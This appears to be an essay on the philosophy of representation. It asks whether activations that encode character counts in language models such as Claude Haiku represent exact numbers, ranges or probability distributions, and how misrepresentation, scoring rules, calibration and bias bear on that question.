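The readout component gives the precise-value view a clear case of exact content. But in both studies, the models received numbers as symbols. An animal looking at dots, or Haiku counting characters, has to estimate the quantity, so the exact identity found in these studies doesn't show that such estimates have exact contents.

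The range view is strongest if what a point represents depends on how the network uses it. Identifying a number requires a finer distinction than comparing it with one 10 or more away, so the same activation could represent a range for one component and an exact number for another. A defender of the view would still need to explain why the range has the width it does, and a width proportional to the number wouldn't explain this network's errors.

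The weights with which the network divides its attention between two numbers affect its answer, but they don't work as probabilities. They might seem to fit the distribution view because they add up to 1. But if they were the probabilities that each number is the larger, the network's answer should switch when they reach 0.5. For pairs with the larger number first, the network started to be right more often than not when the weight on that number was about 0.44 for small numbers and 0.35 for large ones.

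The researchers could also predict the numbers very well from a direction only weakly aligned with the order direction (R² = 0.98, cosine similarity 0.22). An informational theorist could count that direction as representing the number because it reliably indicates the number. On a use-based theory, the direction would represent the number only if it also affected what the network does. Cacioli's results from larger models also suggest looking at use as well as information, because the clearest magnitude geometry was not in the layer with the most influence on the answers.

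## When an imprecise point misrepresents

Suppose a line of text has 42 characters, but a language model's activation lies at the point typical of 45. Suppose also that the true counts for such activations have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, which is consistent with the error of Haiku's probes. Whether the model has misrepresented the line depends on what the point represents.

If the point represents exactly 45 characters when the actual count is 42, the state is false. If it represents "40 to 50", the state is accurate. If it represents a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, it gives 42 a probability of about 6.7%, which doesn't make the state true or false.

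These verdicts are a poor guide to how useful the state is. With a limit of 50 characters, "aluminum" no longer fits once the line has 42. The false content "exactly 45" leads to the right decision, because 45 characters also leave too little room. The accurate content "40 to 50" doesn't settle whether the word fits, because it would fit after 40 or 41 characters. The distribution gives a 76% chance that the word doesn't fit. But if the next word were "silver", which fits after 42 characters but not after 45, "exactly 45" would lead to a mistake.

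### Scoring a distribution

A scoring rule assigns a number to how well a probability distribution predicted the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution the outcomes come from. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

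One strictly proper rule in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) is the logarithmic score:

score = −ln p(true value)

Lower scores are better. In our example, the state gives 42 a probability of 0.067, so its score is 2.71. It would have scored 2.53 if the line had 45 characters and 7.03 if it had 60.

A single score doesn't show whether the state's spread is right. This table compares three states that all have a mean of 45 but different standard deviations. The last column averages over many lines, whose true counts have a standard deviation of 5 around the state's mean:

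| Standard deviation in the state | Score when the count is 42 | Average score over many lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.74 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 3.27 | 3.35 |

On this one line, the overconfident state with a standard deviation of 2 does almost as well as the state with the correct spread. Over many lines it does much worse, because it gives almost no probability to errors of 8 or 10 characters, which are fairly common.

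The overconfident state is also badly *calibrated*. A system is calibrated if outcomes happen as often as the probabilities it assigns them. The state with a standard deviation of 2 assigns a 68% probability to counts within 2 characters of its mean, but only 31% of the true counts are that close. We can discover this only by checking many lines.

Calibration isn't enough for a good representation. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, a model that gave each of them the same probability on every line would be perfectly calibrated, but its average logarithmic score would be 5.01. This score rewards both calibration and narrowing down the possibilities.

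We can compare a distribution with a single value using the continuous ranked probability score, which is in the same units as the quantity. For a single value, the score equals the distance from the truth. In our example, "exactly 45" scores 3 characters and the distribution scores 1.87. Over many lines, the averages are about 4.0 and 2.8. The distribution's lower scores aren't evidence that the state represents a distribution, because an exact value with a separate signal of its uncertainty would get the same scores.

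### The trade-off between error and information

With unbiased normal errors that have a standard deviation of 5, an estimate rounded to a whole number is exactly right about 8% of the time. Before rounding, it is within 5 characters of the true count about 68% of the time, and within 10 about 95% of the time. So we can make most of the same states accurate just by giving them wider contents:

| Content of a state with a best estimate of 45 | How often such contents are accurate | Information, in bits |
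| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 45 | 8% | 7.2 |
| 40 to 50 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 35 to 55 | 95% | 2.8 |
| 1 to 150 | 100% | 0 |

The last column shows how far each content narrows down 150 equally likely counts. The content "1 to 150" can't be false in these texts, but it provides no information about the line.

To choose the best width, we have to decide how to weigh error against width. Suppose the penalty is one point for a false content and 0.04 points for each character of width. The total penalty is then lowest for a range that extends 5.9 characters on either side of the estimate. If the penalty per character is 0.02, the best range extends 8.3 characters on either side. If it is more than about 0.08, the best content is a single number, even though it will usually be false. We can't determine which penalty is right from how often each content is accurate.

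### A probe's error and the model's error

The spread of 5 comes from probes, and a probe's error isn't necessarily the model's. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two differ greatly. Earlier probes recovered the values of printed numbers from language models only roughly, which suggested that the models represent numbers imprecisely. But the vectors for number tokens follow wave-like patterns, which those probes didn't allow for. Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe from sine and cosine waves, and in most of the models they tested, it identified integers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly, including integers it hadn't seen in training. The probe scored zero on random vectors, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

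The probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, but that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so the probe probably doesn't suit the way this model encodes numbers.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) treats a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the representation's accuracy. This is reasonable for the information an activation contains. But later layers may use less of that information than a good probe does, so a probe can also make a model look more accurate than it is.

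### Should a theory attribute as little error as possible?

On the precise-value view, the states in our example are false 92% of the time. The approximate contents that Lyons defends would make most of the same states accurate. This might seem to favor approximate contents, on the grounds that a theory is better, other things being equal, if it attributes less error to a system. The argument has some appeal, because it seems odd to say that a system that usually guides behavior well is almost always wrong.

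"Other things being equal" matters here, because if we cared only about avoiding error, we should prefer "1 to 150" to "40 to 50".

Clarke and Beck also warn against fitting contents to noise, though they are defending a preference for contents that already appear in our scientific theories, such as numbers, rather than replying to this argument. Since all mental representation is noisy, they argue, we could always improve the fit by inventing a new content. But this would be *overfitting*, like drawing a curve through every data point, and we would miss genuine connections between the mind and the world. They allow exceptions where a system systematically confuses two things. For example, psychologists think that young children have a concept that doesn't distinguish heat from temperature.

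An interval such as "40 to 50" uses only ordinary numbers, and Clarke and Beck accept intervals as possible contents. Their warning matters most when we choose the interval's width to match the errors. Suppose someone is estimating how many dots they see, and dimmer light raises the standard deviation of their errors from 5 to 8. To keep their states accurate 68% of the time, we would have to widen "40 to 50" to "37 to 53". We would then have to say that the dim light changed what their states mean rather than making them wrong more often. If we keep the width at 5 on either side, their accuracy falls from 68% to 47%, which better describes what dim light does.

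A defender of ranges should therefore set the width on independent grounds, such as how the system uses the state, and accept whatever error rate results. That makes the argument for attributing less error much weaker, because a low error rate can no longer be the reason for choosing the width.

Implying frequent error is also probably not a serious flaw in a theory. People consistently see hills as steeper than they are, yet we don't conclude that vision represents something other than slope. In our example, the average error is only about 4 characters, and a system can be useful even if it is slightly wrong nearly all the time.

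### Accuracy in degrees

Another response is to adopt Ball's suggestion that accuracy comes in degrees. "Exactly 45" would then be only slightly inaccurate of a line with 42 characters, so its being strictly false would matter less.

This weakens the argument for attributing less error, but we need a scale to measure degrees of error. Representing 42 as 45 and 6 as 9 are both errors of three, but on a logarithmic scale the second is almost six times as large. Weber's law may make the logarithmic scale seem natural for number perception, but line breaking depends on the difference in characters.

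We also can't determine what a state represents from degrees of accuracy. To say that a state is slightly inaccurate when the count is 42, we have to know what would make it fully accurate. If its content is "exactly 45", only a count of 45 characters would. If its content is "40 to 50", any count in that range would, so the state isn't inaccurate at all at 42. At 38, it would be somewhat inaccurate on both views. The proposal is a useful addition to either view but gives us no reason to prefer one, and the precise-value view already has a natural way to measure degrees of inaccuracy, by the size of the error.

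### Scatter and bias

Besides scatter, estimates can have a bias, which means that their average is off. The two combine as follows:

(typical error)² = bias² + scatter²

The typical error here is the root mean squared error. Suppose one model's estimates for lines with 42 characters average 42, with a standard deviation of 5. Another model's estimates for the same lines average 45, with a standard deviation of 4. Both models have a typical error of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5².

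The two models score nearly the same on both the precise-value and range views. Each model's rounded estimates are exactly right about 8% of the time. The true count is within 5 characters of the estimate 68% of the time for the first model and 67% for the second. The second model's bias shows only in the direction of its errors. Its estimates are too high 77% of the time, whereas if a distribution centered on the estimate were calibrated, the true count would fall below the estimate only half the time.

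If lines with 42 characters usually put a model at the point we have labeled 45, the model may be biased or our label may be wrong. On an informational theory, the point would represent something close to 42, so there would be no bias. On a theory based on use, the bias is real if later layers respond to the point as they should to 45 characters, for instance by breaking lines too early.

Relabeling doesn't work if the bias occurs only in unusual texts. The point still corresponds to 45 characters in ordinary texts, so a label that fit the unusual texts would be wrong for ordinary ones.

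### Counting illusions

Gurnee and colleagues may have found a bias of this kind. They compare it to visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks.

Some of the attention heads that help Haiku count characters normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of code changes, however, they attend from a line break to the characters "@@". The "@@" marks a division in the record, so it can make sense to start counting there instead of at the last line break. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text, which isn't code, without changing the length of the lines. The heads then attended to "@@" as well, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break.

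They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few had a large effect, including "@@", ">>" and "||", and most of these were related to code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the prediction more.

The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku to compare text lengths directly. If the part of a text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, Haiku correctly chose the alternative as shorter. This suggests Haiku was comparing the alternative with only the part after "@@".

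Suppose "@@" ends 20 characters into a line of 42, and Haiku's activation moves to the point typical of 22. This would be a misrepresentation on every view:

- "Exactly 22" is too low by 20.
- "17 to 27" doesn't include 42.
- A distribution with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 5 gives 42 a probability of about 1 in 37,000, and its logarithmic score is 10.5.

If a smaller shift moved the activation to the point typical of 40, "exactly 40" would be false but "35 to 45" would still be accurate. The shift could change what the model does, because "aluminum" fits after 40 characters but not after 42. On the range view, an illusion can therefore change a model's behavior without making its state inaccurate.

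Gurnee and colleagues report how the insertions changed attention and the probability of a line break, but these changes don't show where the activation went. The insertion might have lowered the count, made the count more uncertain, or affected Haiku's estimate of the line width. If it only made the count more uncertain, a calibrated distribution would become wider and Haiku's state would contain less information about the line, but the state needn't be wrong. The direct comparisons make a shifted count more plausible. Researchers could test this by applying the count probes to the altered text.

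Even if the activation did shift to 22, it might be an accurate count of the 22 characters after "@@". In Cummins's terms, the content would then be accurate for that part of the line but not for the target, the whole line. The later layers use the count to decide whether the next word fits on the line, which is a good reason to treat the whole line as the target and the state as an error. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Haiku may be misapplying something it learned from code, where starting the count at "@@" would be appropriate.

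### Misrepresentation as a condition of representing

A theory of representation has to allow for error, but some notions of information don't. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that a state can't carry false information in Dretske's strict sense. If representing were just carrying information in that sense, an activation could never misrepresent anything.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform a task, and an activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

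She proposes a test for each criterion. To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict the property. To test for use, the researcher changes an activation so that suitable probes become less certain about the property, without changing anything else, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activation to match the true value of the property. If this improves the output, the original activation misrepresented the property.

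In her example, BERT, an early language model, misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that an activation misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the activation to represent it as a noun should raise BERT's confidence that the sentence is grammatical.

Harding also separates how much information an activation carries from whether it is right. She measures information by how concentrated a probe's probabilities are. If an activation leads a probe to give every count the same probability, it carries no information about the count. If it leads the probe to give a 99% probability to a count of 60 when there are 42 characters, it carries a lot of information, but the probe's prediction is wrong. The probe stands in for the later layers because we don't know exactly how they decode the activation. Harding considers it an open problem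 which probes are suitable stand-ins.

We can apply her test to our case by moving the activation from the average for 45 to the average for 42. If the next word is "aluminum", the line should break either way, so the correction has no clear benefit. If the next word is "silver", the correction should prevent a mistake. The test detects only errors that harm the output, so by its standard the same state can misrepresent the count before "silver" but not before "aluminum", even though "exactly 45" is false in both cases.

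The test also requires us to choose how finely to divide the possible values. Moving from 45 to 42 is a correction if we use single counts, but not if we use ranges such as "40 to 50", because both values fall in the same range. On the distribution view, correcting the state would mean assigning all the probability to the true value, 42. Even a well-calibrated distribution centered on 42 would then count as a misrepresentation if certainty would have improved the prediction. This treats uncertainty as error, which a defender of distributions shouldn't accept.

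The intervention by Kadlčík and colleagues comes close to this test for number. In Llama 3 1B, their probe misread the vectors for only four integers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted these vectors to fit the pattern of the others, the model's error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is some evidence that the original vectors misrepresented their numbers, although the adjustment may also have changed other information in them. Most of the errors remained, so they probably had other causes.

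Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts versions of Harding's criteria for information and use but rejects the one for misrepresentation. Someone who uses only the highways will do as well with a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else as with a perfect map. Someone with a perfect map can get lost by holding it the wrong way around. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant, though only for identifying beliefs.

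Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two places in the city, not just one trip. Similarly, we might want one verdict on Haiku's count that holds whatever the next word is. An error of three will sometimes matter, which is a reason to count it as an error even when the next word is "aluminum".

These objections show that the test is a poor definition of misrepresentation, but the requirement that error be possible is still useful for choosing what content to assign to a point. It rules out "1 to 150" for texts whose counts never leave that range, whereas a preference for less error would not. Most distributions can't be simply false, so on the distribution view we would have to require instead that a poor score or bad calibration be possible.

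### What a claim of error has to specify

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a testable claim about a model's representations has to specify the model, the location in the model, the range of inputs and the property. It should also make clear whether it means that a probe can decode the property or that the model uses it.

Even the property that a point represents is easy to misidentify. Gurnee and colleagues include the current token in the character count. A researcher who left it out would find Haiku's estimates consistently too high by the length of that token. Early in their study, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes because they trained them on quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. A large error from such a probe would not show that Haiku had miscounted.

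To claim that a model misrepresents a quantity, a researcher must say what content the state has and what standard it fails to meet. "The state is off by three" is enough if the content is an exact number. If the content is a range, the researcher must give and justify its width. If it is a distribution, they need a score or a measure of calibration over a stated set of texts. They should also report bias and scatter separately.

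Finally, researchers need evidence that the model's representation of the quantity caused the mistake. Claude Haiku can count correctly and still put a line break in the wrong place because it predicted a different next word.

"Haiku miscounts after '@@'" is therefore too vague to test. A better claim would be that, in prose with 50-character lines, inserting "@@" moves Haiku's activations after layer 1 to points typical of counts at least 10 characters too low, and that moving them back restores the line breaks. If both were true, the states would be false on the precise-value view. They would also be false on the range view if the range extended less than 10 characters on either side. On the distribution view, we would also need to know how much probability the represented distribution still placed on the true count.
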